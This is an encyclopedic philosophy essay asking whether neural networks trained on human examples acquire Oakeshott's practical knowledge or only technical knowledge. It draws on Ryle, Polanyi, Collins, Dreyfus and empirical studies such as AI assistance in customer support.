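# Whether machine learning from human examples acquires practical or only technical knowledge

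## What is practical knowledge, and why was it thought to be beyond the reach of rules?

Practical knowledge is the part of a skill that exists only in practice and that the skilled person cannot fully state as rules. The English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1901–1990) gave the term this sense in the 1940s and contrasted it with technical knowledge, which can be written down in a manual. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi and the economist Friedrich Hayek reached related positions in the same period. All four held that people know how to do many things they never learned as rules.

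Computer programs once depended on rules that people had written. The neural networks behind current artificial intelligence learn instead from human text, recorded behaviour and human judgements of their output, which is closer, at least on the surface, to how these writers thought people pass on competence. Whether such a network acquires practical knowledge, or only technical knowledge and a good imitation of the rest, depends first on what the four meant by these terms and how good their reasons were.

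### Technical and practical knowledge

Oakeshott (1947) argued in *Rationalism in Politics* that every skilled activity involves two sorts of knowledge. Technical knowledge is whatever part of the activity a person could formulate precisely as rules, principles, directions or maxims. Nobody need have done so yet, and Oakeshott allowed that it might take special insight. His examples include the Highway Code for driving and the cookery book for cooking. Practical knowledge "exists only in use", and no set of rules captures it. It is not esoteric, since people share it all the time through customary ways of doing things, which is why he was also willing to call it traditional knowledge.

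Two people with the same cookery book can both read that the onions should soften over a low heat. A good cook can also tell when they are soft enough, notices that this bag of flour takes up more water than the last one, and tastes a sauce and knows what it lacks. A better book could add some of this, such as a time, a weight or a description of the colour, and whatever it adds counts as technique. Oakeshott claims that however long the book grows, the good cook knows more than what "is or may be written down".

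Oakeshott held that technical and practical knowledge are present together in any real activity, and that neither can replace the other. He denied that technical knowledge, the kind found in books, tells us what to do while practical knowledge tells us how to do it. A doctor making a diagnosis is still working out what is wrong, and already needs both. He also denied that technique covers the means and practice the ends.

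Technical and practical knowledge differ most in how people acquire them. A student can get technical knowledge from a book or a correspondence course, learn much of it by heart and apply it mechanically. Practical knowledge, Oakeshott wrote, "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired", through "continuous contact with one who is perpetually practising it". A pupil who learns a technique from a master discovers that they have acquired something else as well, without separate lessons and often without being able to say what it is. Pianists acquire artistry this way, and scientists acquire a sense of when the technique is leading their work astray. Later in the same essay, Oakeshott complained that technical schools were replacing apprenticeship, and that their training, because it covered only technique, stayed "insoluble until it is immersed in the acid of practice".

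Oakeshott used "Rationalism" to name the belief that technical knowledge is all the knowledge there is. He traced it to the early seventeenth century and above all to Francis Bacon, who wanted a method of discovery that any inquirer could learn by heart and apply mechanically to any subject. Oakeshott thought Rationalism was attractive because a technique seems to start from nothing and end in certainty. He called this an illusion, because nobody can teach even the rules of a game to an empty mind. Someone who knows one game learns the next quickly, but someone who had never met a rule of any kind would be a hopeless pupil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) rightly adds that practical knowledge is fallible too, since experience and judgement can go wrong.

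The essay describes more than it proves. Oakeshott said outright that refuting Rationalism was not his object, and for the central point, that part of the cook's knowledge could never go into any book, he relied on examples that he expected readers to recognise. A determined Rationalist can answer that the book is simply unfinished. Meeting that answer takes an argument about rules in general, and Ryle had published one the year before. (McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, thinks it likely that the two men worked independently, though the dates alone hardly settle it.)

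### The regress of rules

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He argued against the view, which he called intellectualist, that acting intelligently means first considering a proposition about how to act and then acting on it. He asked his audience to imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may think of it but not see how it applies to the position in front of him. Further maxims about when to use the maxims would not solve this, because he could recite those too and still fail to apply them.

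The general argument behind the example runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a person can do a thing skilfully only by following a rule.
2. A rule is general and a situation is particular, so the person has to judge whether the rule fits this case and what it requires here.
3. People make such judgements well or badly, so judging is itself a skilled act.
4. On the opening supposition, then, the person needs another rule, a rule for applying the rule.
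5. That rule is general as well. Applying it takes another judgement, which takes another rule, and so on without end.
6. Nobody who had to complete the series before acting would ever act. People do act skilfully, so at some point they apply a rule without following a further one, and the opening supposition is false.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of using a screwdriver. Someone following written instructions must already know what a screw is and how to use the tool. If that knowledge also consisted of instructions, they would need to know how to apply those too. Law has the same difficulty. Even a rule as simple as "no vehicles in the park", an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, requires someone to decide what counts as a vehicle. If a longer rule names bicycles, someone must still decide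 whether it covers tricycles.

The argument is older than Ryle. Nyíri (1988), in *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, finds it in Immanuel Kant, who described understanding as a matter of rules and judgement as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. Applying rules for judging would itself require judgement, so Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician may know the rules of pathology well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them to patients, because he lacks either natural judgement or enough examples and practice. Kant thought that examples sharpen a talent the learner already has, and did not suggest that they could supply it to someone who lacks it.

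Ryle extended the argument from judgement to every kind of intelligence. If an intelligent act needs a prior act of thinking, that thinking can also be done well or stupidly, so it needs an earlier act of thinking, and so on without end. No intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle also argued that there is a gap between considering a maxim and moving one's hands. Whatever bridges the gap would have to both understand the maxim and produce the movement, and we would have to ask again how it gets from one to the other. He made the same point about logic with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premisses of an argument and understands its conclusion, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a premiss saying that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts that as well and still does not see that the conclusion follows. More premisses will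 not help him, because he lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from them.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) wrote that explicit knowledge is of use only to someone who tacitly understands and applies it, so all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Hayek, whom Nyíri quotes, shifted the question from applying rules to communicating them. He argued that a mind always follows some rules that it cannot communicate "in its then prevailing state". It may later become able to communicate them, but only by acquiring higher rules that it cannot communicate in turn. Hayek therefore held that a mind can never say everything at once, but not that any particular piece of knowledge must remain unsayable for ever. For Hayek, what a mind cannot communicate is still a rule, whereas Oakeshott's practical knowledge does not have the form of rules.

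How much the regress proves depends on its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes clear that Ryle used "knowing-that" to mean considering recipes or instructions in order to guide one's actions. The argument is decisive against the view that a person looks up a rule before each act. An opponent can retreat to the view that experts run through their rules quickly and unconsciously, as native speakers might do with grammar, which *The Connectionist Mind* calls the Helmholtz hypothesis. Ryle dismissed this move as a "shuffle", because a fool could hold any number of implicit truths and use them badly. His reply works if someone has to use the rules, but it is much weaker if they are built into a mechanism and operate automatically, because then nobody has to apply them and the regress stops. Nyíri, writing in the 1980s, already thought that computer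 programs had made the argument somewhat less impressive.

The regress also does not show that any given skill contains a part that nobody could describe, and Ryle never said that it did. He held that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he noted that Izaak Walton had extracted such principles from fishing, Mrs Beeton from cookery and Aristotle from reasoning. But the practice comes first, as Ryle put it: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Mrs Beeton's recipes describe how good cooks cook, and they help novices, but a chef's excellence lies in cooking, not in quoting recipes. Ryle could accept that a complete account of a skill exists and still say that a person who had mastered the account might lack the skill, whereas Oakeshott denied that there could be a complete account.

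Ryle also distinguished two ways of learning through practice, drill and training. Drill, he said, produces habits that operate without intelligence, as when a circus seal performs a trick or a recruit learns to slope arms. Training teaches people to judge their own performance and to recognise and correct mistakes. Both use repetition, so an observer cannot tell them apart by repetition alone. It is less clear what the trained person has acquired. McIntyre finds Ryle wavering between a capacity and a disposition, and notes that a footballer with a ruined knee has lost the capacity to play but still knows how. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, goes further and questions the idea, long associated with Ryle, that these are two types of knowledge.

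### A true rule that helps nobody ride

Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what a person knows but cannot put into words. Most people, for example, can pick a familiar face out of a large crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi explained this by the way attention works. When people recognise a face, they have what he called focal awareness of the whole and subsidiary awareness of the features, which they rely on without attending to them. A skilled performance can even break down when attention shifts to the details, as when a pianist thinks about his fingers and seizes up.

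Polanyi found experimental support in the work of the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they could not identify the syllables. Another psychologist disputed the result for some years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it. If the result holds, people can learn a regularity from examples and act on it without being able to report it. This finding is more modest than Polanyi's claim that the same power is at work in scientific discovery.

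His best-known example is the bicycle. A rider who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting turn holds the bicycle up. Polanyi gave the rule as a proportion: the radius of the turn should vary with the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. In full, for a steady turn, it reads:

curvature of the path = g × tan(lean angle) ÷ speed²

Curvature is one divided by the turning radius, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a lean of 5°, the top line of the formula is about 0.86. A rider doing 5 metres per second, an ordinary town speed, needs a turn with a radius of 25 ÷ 0.86, or about 29 metres. Doubling the speed to 10 metres per second at the same lean makes the radius four times as large, about 117 metres. If the rider doing 5 metres per second leans over to 10°, the radius shrinks to about 14 metres.

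The rule is true, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it would not help them. On a bicycle with a metre between its axles, a 29-metre radius means turning the front wheel by roughly two degrees, and a 117-metre radius by about half a degree. The rider would have to measure the lean and the speed, calculate the radius and make a correction of that size, then start again a moment later when both measurements had changed. The formula also gives only the radius, so the rider would need a second rule for how to move the arms to achieve it. Polanyi wrote, "Such knowledge is ineffectual, unless known tacitly." He still thought written instructions could be useful. Someone who has memorised a driving manual can match the text to the pedals once at the wheel, and with practice learns to drive with the words at the back of the mind.

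Nyíri was not persuaded by the bicycle example. He saw nothing in the skill that could not in principle be put into words, and the formula already puts a good part of it into words. He also remembered no apprenticeship. He had seen other people cycling, but he learned by falling off until he sometimes stayed on. He had the same doubt about Ryle's example of a sailor boy who can tie knots but probably could not describe them, since the boy might describe them perfectly well if he had a good vocabulary for knots. These are fair objections. The bicycle example shows, as Ryle argued, that having a skill is different from having a correct statement of its rule, but it does not support the idea that skill passes only from a master to a pupil.

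Polanyi had better examples of that idea. A doctor has to recognise an accentuated second sound of the pulmonary artery, for instance, and textbook descriptions of the diseases that produce it are no use to a doctor who cannot hear it. In the passage that Nyíri quotes, the student listens to patients whom an expert has identified as having the sign, and to others without it, until the student can tell them apart to an expert's satisfaction. Polanyi described apprenticeship in similar terms. By watching and imitating the master, the apprentice unknowingly picks up the rules of the craft, including some that the master follows but could not state. To learn this way, the apprentice must to some degree surrender uncritically to the master's example, and so to a tradition. Like Hayek, Polanyi wrote of hidden rules, which an observer might in principle discover. That is harder to say of the practical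 knowledge Oakeshott had in mind.

### How much could people say after all?

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it from being explicit. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but has not been, because people keep it secret, forget to mention it, or do not realise that someone else needs it. The sailor boy's knots probably belong here. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. Scientists may be able to describe it, as they can describe balancing on a bicycle, but people cannot perform the skill by following the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person has it only by taking part in that society's life. Riding a bicycle through traffic is an example, because the rider has to know what a driver's glance or hesitation means, which varies from place to place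 and changes over time.

A good cook draws on three kinds of practical knowledge: a trick that the recipe's author never thought to mention, a feel for dough, and a sense of what to serve at a funeral. Oakeshott does not distinguish between them, though some are harder to put into rules than others. The recipe's author could explain the trick if questioned more patiently. The feel for dough cannot be reduced to rules because of limits in the human body and brain, which a machine may not share. Knowing what to serve at a funeral is the hardest to put into rules, because what is fitting depends on what a community currently accepts.

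Nyíri distinguished secondary traditions from primary ones. Secondary traditions carry information that people could in principle state outright, though perhaps less conveniently. In a primary tradition, the knowledge is lost when separated from the way people hand it down, or survives only in a setting different in kind from the one where the tradition operated. The weak traditionalist thesis is that all traditions are secondary, and useful, while the strong thesis is that there are primary ones as well. Nyíri held the strong thesis and attributed it to Oakeshott and Ryle, though the attribution to Ryle fits poorly with his concession that one can always in principle explain a skilled person's success. Cycling does not support the strong thesis, because a formula for it exists and people learn it without a master. Evidence for the thesis would have to come from activities such as language,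 law and politics, where a community maintains the standard for doing well.

### Written rules and learned weights

The first programs to rival human specialists were expert systems, which engineers built from if-then rules after interviewing experts. A medical system might contain the rule that if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, meningitis is possible. Textbook knowledge was easy to encode, but the rules of thumb that experts had learned through experience were the hardest part, because the experts seldom knew what they were. Engineers had to extract these rules "one jewel at a time", in a phrase that Nyíri quotes.

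A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output, and it contains no such list. During training, a program compares the network's output with an example of the right output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Engineers write this training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished network works. In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, the examples are passages of human text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next, and the adjustment raises the probability of the one the author wrote.

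## What would show that a machine has practical knowledge and is not merely imitating it?

Writers disagree about what practical knowledge involves, so a machine can meet one standard for it and fail another. A language model can now write a recipe that a good cook might have written, but that does not settle whether it has practical knowledge. Some writers hold that a machine has a skill if it does what a skilled person does, in new cases as well as familiar ones. Others also require that the right kind of inner structure cause the performance. Philosophers influenced by Martin Heidegger tend to require participation, meaning a body, a stake in what happens or membership of a community.

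### Performance

Among the critics of Rationalism, Ryle comes closest to judging practical knowledge by performance, since he thought a chef's excellence lay in the cooking. But he also distinguished drill from training, and one good performance proves little because it could come from either.

AI researchers sometimes accept weaker evidence of practical knowledge. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of the solved one, and credits it with tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense because it contains no symbolic statement of how to do this. But complete rules for solving a maze are easy to write down, and the network lacks only a written version of them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses a better example, Cook Ding, the butcher in an ancient Chinese story, who meets more combinations of wrist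 angle, force and resistance than any list of if-then rules could cover. Robots programmed with rules had similar difficulties, and robots that learn by imitation and trial and error have done better. The paper concludes that the butcher's skill, a robot's dexterity and a language model's command of language share one structure. This conclusion is hasty, since two systems can both succeed where rules fail and still work quite differently inside.

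Behaviour alone does not always show how a machine reaches its answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network may use the ears, pointed for cats and floppy for dogs, or the pupils, slits for cats and round for dogs. Both rules give the same answers on ordinary pictures, and only an odd case, such as a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils, would show which one it uses. Budding also describes a real network that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. It passed its test because the test pictures came from the same collection.

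### Inner structure

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge that considers what causes a system's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and Budding builds on it. An expert system knows its rules explicitly, because it stores them and looks them up. At the other extreme, a system may merely behave as a rule describes. Davies placed tacit knowledge between the two. A system with tacit knowledge of a rule contains no statement of it, but the rule correctly describes a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about the sights of Paris and Berlin.

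- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must represent something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism, a "causal common factor", must produce them all. A single mechanism would handle every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, however worded. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might give the same answers, but it would fail this condition.
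- Syntactic structure: inputs with a shared meaning must also share some physical property, such as a pattern of activity, that sends them to the same mechanism. (This use of "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar.)

An experimenter can tell the systematic network from the memorising one by altering part of it and seeing how many answers change. Altering the common mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering a single memorised item changes only one answer.

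Davies denied that typical neural networks meet the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern shifts with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If these patterns have no property in common, they may engage different mechanisms, and causal systematicity fails as well.

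Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. She argues that similar vectors are enough where Davies required an identical property, provided that similar inputs do pass through the same mechanism. As evidence that they do, she cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). They corrupted a network's internal activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which parts brought back the right answer. Parts of the middle layers mattered most. The researchers then rewrote weights there to make the network place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to rewordings of the sentence and largely left unrelated facts alone, as one would expect if similar inputs passed through a common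 mechanism.

Budding acknowledges several limits. Some edits failed to carry over and some changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many different computations. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the tracing method may not have found where the mechanism is. A fact may also be spread over several layers, and the experiments she relies on used GPT-J, an early language model. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (November 2025), Budding assessed two methods of this kind and still called the evidence "convincing, albeit preliminary".

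This result is also hard to apply to practical knowledge, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is a fact that can be written in a guidebook. The experiments therefore show at most that a network holds technical knowledge tacitly. Budding distinguishes knowledge that is tacit only because its rule takes work to find from knowledge that nobody could describe even in principle. Oakeshott's practical knowledge is of the second kind. If researchers find a mechanism and can state the rule it follows, they have found technical knowledge by his definition. Davies's conditions are still useful because they distinguish a general ability from a store of memorised answers, which no critic of Rationalism would accept as skill.

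### Participation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from 1965 onwards, drew on Heidegger's description of a person using a hammer. The person exercises a skill rather than consulting facts about hammers. The skill makes sense only among other tools, purposes and social roles, and he has it because he grew up among them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, treats common sense as know-how of this kind. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn what to expect of them without acquiring a theory of them. Rule-based AI needed such a theory, and the brothers doubted that one existed.

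Dreyfus was more welcoming to neural networks. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992) discusses NETtalk, a network that learned from examples to pronounce English text. Researchers trained it several times from different starting weights and found no consistent set of higher-order features in the results. Dreyfus concluded that a system can cope without a theory of what it is coping with, which he called "bad news for rationalism". He conceded in a note that NETtalk did noticeably worse on new text. Sharkey, in *Dreyfus on AI*, thinks Dreyfus was much too receptive to such networks because he gave too little weight to consciousness.

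Dreyfus doubted, however, that networks would generalise as people do. A network has to treat new inputs as the same type as old ones, and the examples never determine what counts as the same type. He described an army network that seemed to recognise tanks in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day. He gave no source for the story, and the horse watermark is a better-documented case of the same failure. Dreyfus argued that people agree about which similarities matter partly because they have similar bodies. They normally see an object and its mirror image as alike, and would think a machine stupid if it instead grouped objects by their shadows.

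He also thought that when a machine is trained on labelled examples, the person who chooses the examples supplies the intelligence. He saw reinforcement learning as a step forward, since the feedback comes from the world, and cited a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing itself. But a programmer still has to write the rule that defines success. Most of life has no such rule, and people sense directly, through their needs and emotions, whether they are acting appropriately. The brothers had concluded in 1988 that a network able to learn human-like associations from its own experience must "share our needs, desires, and emotions and have a humanlike body". Harry Collins, who reviewed the 1992 book in *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), puts more weight on socialisation than on the body.

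Learned networks have since begun to control robots, which give them bodies of a sort. *Transforming Agency* (2024) judged it too early to say how well these machines would learn to cope with the physical world. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls robot models trained on real movements a genuine advance, but objects that learning language first and then using it to control a body reverses the order of human development.

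### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it is mathematically impossible for AI to equal human intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher who edited a book on practical knowledge with Nyíri in the 1980s. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, applies their argument to knowing how:

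1. Tasks such as minding children in an unfamiliar house or resolving a dispute call for practical knowledge, and a machine could do them only by predicting how complex systems behave. Organisms, families, stock markets and conversations are all complex systems.
2. A trained model can predict only if its training data are representative of the relation between inputs and outputs.
3. The behaviour of a complex system has no regular distribution, so nobody can collect representative data about it.
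4. No trained model can therefore do these tasks.

Simon (2023), reviewing the first edition, called the book's master argument original. Its weak point is the opening premise. A babysitter has no representative data about the family either, and cannot predict what the children will do. She watches them, responds and corrects herself. If a person can manage without prediction in this demanding sense, the argument needs a separate reason why a machine could not. Smith could answer that people are not statistical models, but then his argument would rest on that difference rather than on the unpredictability of families. He also lists language production and interpretation among the tasks at which AI has already succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with his view that every conversation is a complex system.

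Landgrebe and Smith do at least commit themselves to a claim about what machines will fail to do, which evidence can overturn.

### Four tests

Someone who has practical knowledge, as the critics understood it, can do certain things that a mere imitator cannot. Experiments can test for four of these.

One sign of practical knowledge is the ability to cope with cases unlike the examples. The regress of rules starts from the gap between a general rule and a particular situation, which a skilled person can bridge. Oakeshott's cook, for instance, can handle a bag of flour that no recipe covers. A system that has only stored cases, or has picked up an accidental feature of them, does well until a new case differs in a way that its stored cases or that feature can't handle. The experimenter therefore has to test it on cases where the coincidences in the training examples no longer hold. If the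 training pictures of horses had watermarks, the test should include horses without watermarks and watermarked pictures of other things. Choosing more examples at random from the same collection does not test this ability.

Polanyi's example of the cyclist suggests another test, which is whether the machine can recover from a disturbance. A cyclist stays upright by making continual small corrections, and one who exactly repeated yesterday's movements would soon fall off. If practical knowledge exists only in use, it should show when something disrupts the task partway through, such as someone nudging the robot's arm or a customer changing the order after the cooking has begun. A machine that has copied only the demonstrator's movements will fail once it reaches a position that the demonstrator was never in.

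One test is whether the machine notices its own mistakes. This follows from Ryle's distinction between drill and training, since a trained person judges and corrects a performance while giving it. Smith, following Polanyi, makes a similar point about the scientist who can recognise an anomaly in the output of a new apparatus. Dreyfus thought that networks failed this test because they relied on the human user to recognise failures. A chatbot that apologises whenever a user questions its answer isn't noticing its mistakes, so as a control the experimenter has to check whether it raises doubts about its wrong answers more often than about its right ones.

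The remaining test is whether a machine can tell when a rule does not apply, which Ryle's stupid chess player could not. Dreyfus thought networks also could not recognise when their training had become inappropriate, and he gave the 1973 oil crisis as an example of a change that left even human trainers unsure of the right responses. A fair test mixes cases where the rule holds with cases where it does not. A cook should salt the water when the recipe says so, but not when the stock is already salty, and a machine that ignored recipes altogether would get only the second case right.

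### Is participation an empirical standard?

If practical knowledge requires participation, a machine could pass all four tests every time and still lack it. Whether the question is then empirical depends on why participation is required.

Dreyfus mostly made the causal claim that a machine without human concerns and something like a human body will not generalise as people do. He allowed that engineers could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware, at least for restricted domains. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) also makes a causal claim when it attributes language models' falsehoods to their lack of a lived world. These claims are empirical, and a bodiless machine that passed the tests would count heavily against them. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars,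 because computers need explicit instructions and nobody could write them for driving. Driverless taxis now carry passengers on city streets, so Dreyfus was wrong that a computer would need such instructions, though he may have been right that nobody could write them.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that today's networks capture context, which Dreyfus had said rule-based programs could not do, but objects that they do it by calculating which words are relevant to one another, without caring about any of them. No test result is evidence for or against this objection. Observers can establish whether a machine has a body, or whether it learned to move before it learned to talk, but no experiment can show that practical knowledge requires either, because that depends on what the term means.

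This definition is legitimate, but it weakens the case against Rationalism. Oakeshott objected that a person who had only the cookery book would cook worse. If practical knowledge need make no difference to how anyone cooks, a Rationalist can concede that the book leaves it out and keep relying on the book.

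## Do written texts contain know-how, or only what people managed to put into words?

Because a language model begins its training on text, one can argue that it can never acquire practical knowledge. Text contains only what people have put into words, and tacit knowledge is by definition knowledge that they have not. A network that learns from text would therefore learn what people could say about their skills and miss the rest, however much text it is trained on.

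*Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, applies this argument to employment and holds that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone has made it explicit. Its evidence comes from 102 randomized trials of programmes that help people into work, such as training courses and wage subsidies. Similar programmes succeeded in one place and failed in another, and differences in design and context explained only about 30% of the variation. The commentary suggests that the undocumented experience of the people who ran the programmes may explain some of the rest, but measurement error and missing variables would also leave variation unexplained. The commentary also quotes ChatGPT agreeing that it cannot acquire tacit knowledge as people do. The quotation is not evidence for the claim, because a model can repeat a common opinion about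 language models whether or not it is true.

Science provides better evidence that texts omit know-how. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne (2026) describe the early days of one type of gas laser. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was as big as a car battery, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, and a long lead has too much inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. Many builders learned the habit before the reason. This was relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's terms, since people could write it down and eventually did.

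Other knowledge is never written down. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the engineer Venkatesh Narayanamurti point out that scientific articles almost never record failures and dead ends. Researchers hear about these from technicians over lunch or from colleagues at conferences, and some of the knowledge is lost when a postdoc leaves the laboratory. In their view, a model trained on the literature will learn what worked but not the full story of how and why.

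### Descriptions and performances

These examples show that some texts leave out some know-how. The short argument's conclusion is broader, and it depends on using "put into words" in two senses. English speakers write "a lovely little old French clock" and would never write "a French old little lovely clock". Few of them could state the rule for ordering adjectives, but they follow it whenever they write such a phrase, and a network trained to predict the next word does better if it picks up the order. Their sentences therefore contain the rule, even though the writers put only the clock into words.

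A text can describe a practice, as a recipe describes cooking, or it can be an example of the practice itself. A lawyer's written argument is an example of arguing, a working program is an example of programming, and a transcript is an example of conversation. The lawyer may not be able to say why she conceded a particular weak point, or why she conceded it when she did, but a reader or a network can still learn from those choices because they are in the text.

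Many texts describe one skill and demonstrate another. A recipe describes cooking, but it also demonstrates recipe writing, a skill that includes judging how much the reader needs to be told. A network trained on thousands of recipes has examples of that judgement but no examples of anyone tasting a sauce. Similarly, a scientific article demonstrates scientific writing but only describes an experiment.

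| Skill | What the written record mostly holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal argument | Performances: briefs and judgments | Private advice, the mood of a courtroom |
| Programming | Performances: code and later corrections to it | Designs that were discussed and dropped |
| Chess | Performances: the moves of recorded games | Moves that the players considered and rejected |
| Mathematics | Performances: finished proofs | Most of the failed attempts |
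| Customer support by chat | Performances: whole conversations | Very little |
| Cooking | Descriptions: recipes | Taste, smell and the feel of dough |
| Cycling | Descriptions: advice and physics | The corrections that keep a rider upright |
| Laboratory technique | Descriptions: protocols and articles | Movements of the hand, things that went wrong |
| Deciding which research to ignore | Traces: citations, or the lack of them | The judgement itself, which people mostly make silently or in talk |

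The reply to the short argument is therefore strong for skills that people exercise in writing and weak for manual skills. Even where it is strong, it shows only that the know-how has left evidence in the text. A learner may still fail to acquire the know-how from that evidence, just as Ryle's stupid chess player could read a thousand recorded games and still play stupidly.

Collins accepts a good part of this reply. In his research on expertise, people who spend long enough talking with a group of specialists can learn to talk like them without practising the specialism, and can even pass tests in which real members question them. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he writes that in some senses "language contains practice". But he denies that reading the internet amounts to joining a society. Children learn to speak, and learn the difference between truth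 and lies, within a family before they learn to read, and language models have no such upbringing.

### The habits of good support agents

Customer support by chat is a convenient test case because nearly the whole job is typing. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American software firm. Some received an AI assistant that read each chat as it happened and suggested replies. The assistant's developer had further trained GPT-3, an early language model, on a large set of support conversations labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations.

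Good agents differ from poor ones in ways that are hard to put in a manual. They tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, and they know how to calm an angry customer. The developer trained the model on what they had typed instead of interviewing them about this, as the builder of an expert system would have.

The firm introduced the assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Access raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

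One would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the habits of the best agents, who had nothing to gain from their own example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the wording of the chats. They scored how similar in meaning the messages of high-skill and low-skill agents were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score stayed at about 0.55 among agents without the assistant but rose to 0.61 among those with it, mainly because the less skilled agents changed how they wrote. When the assistant broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived, so they had apparently learned something they could use without it.

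This evidence doesn't isolate tacit knowledge, because the assistant also gave agents links to technical documents, which are explicit knowledge, and the developer had separately trained it to prefer sympathetic replies. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates from them are noisy, and the researchers call the comparison of wording only suggestive. But it would be hard to explain the whole result by documents that every agent could already consult. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found signs that such assistance can disrupt the work of top agents.

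### How physicists dismiss a paper

Deciding what to ignore is the hardest skill in the table for a text-trained model, and Collins and Thorne build their case on it. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detectors, which send light through tubes with the air pumped out. The paper looked competent, and one physicist praised its text, equations and figures. But the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins compiled eight reasons for ignoring it.

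1. Their training had directed their attention to some kinds of work and away from others.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to specify.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by the same author.
6. The author had few scientific accomplishments on record.
7. The journal and the paper were "incestuous", with the same few people writing and citing one another.
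8. It was a typical crank attack on relativity, and such attacks were past their sell-by date.

The physicists reported all of these reasons except the first, which Collins, a sociologist, added. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit. Someone could turn the complaint about citations into a numerical index, but would then have to decide how much self-citation is too much. Physicists learn this kind of judgement during a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking in small groups whose members trust one another. Language models have no access to those conversations, and physicists have already made the judgement by the time the results appear in print.

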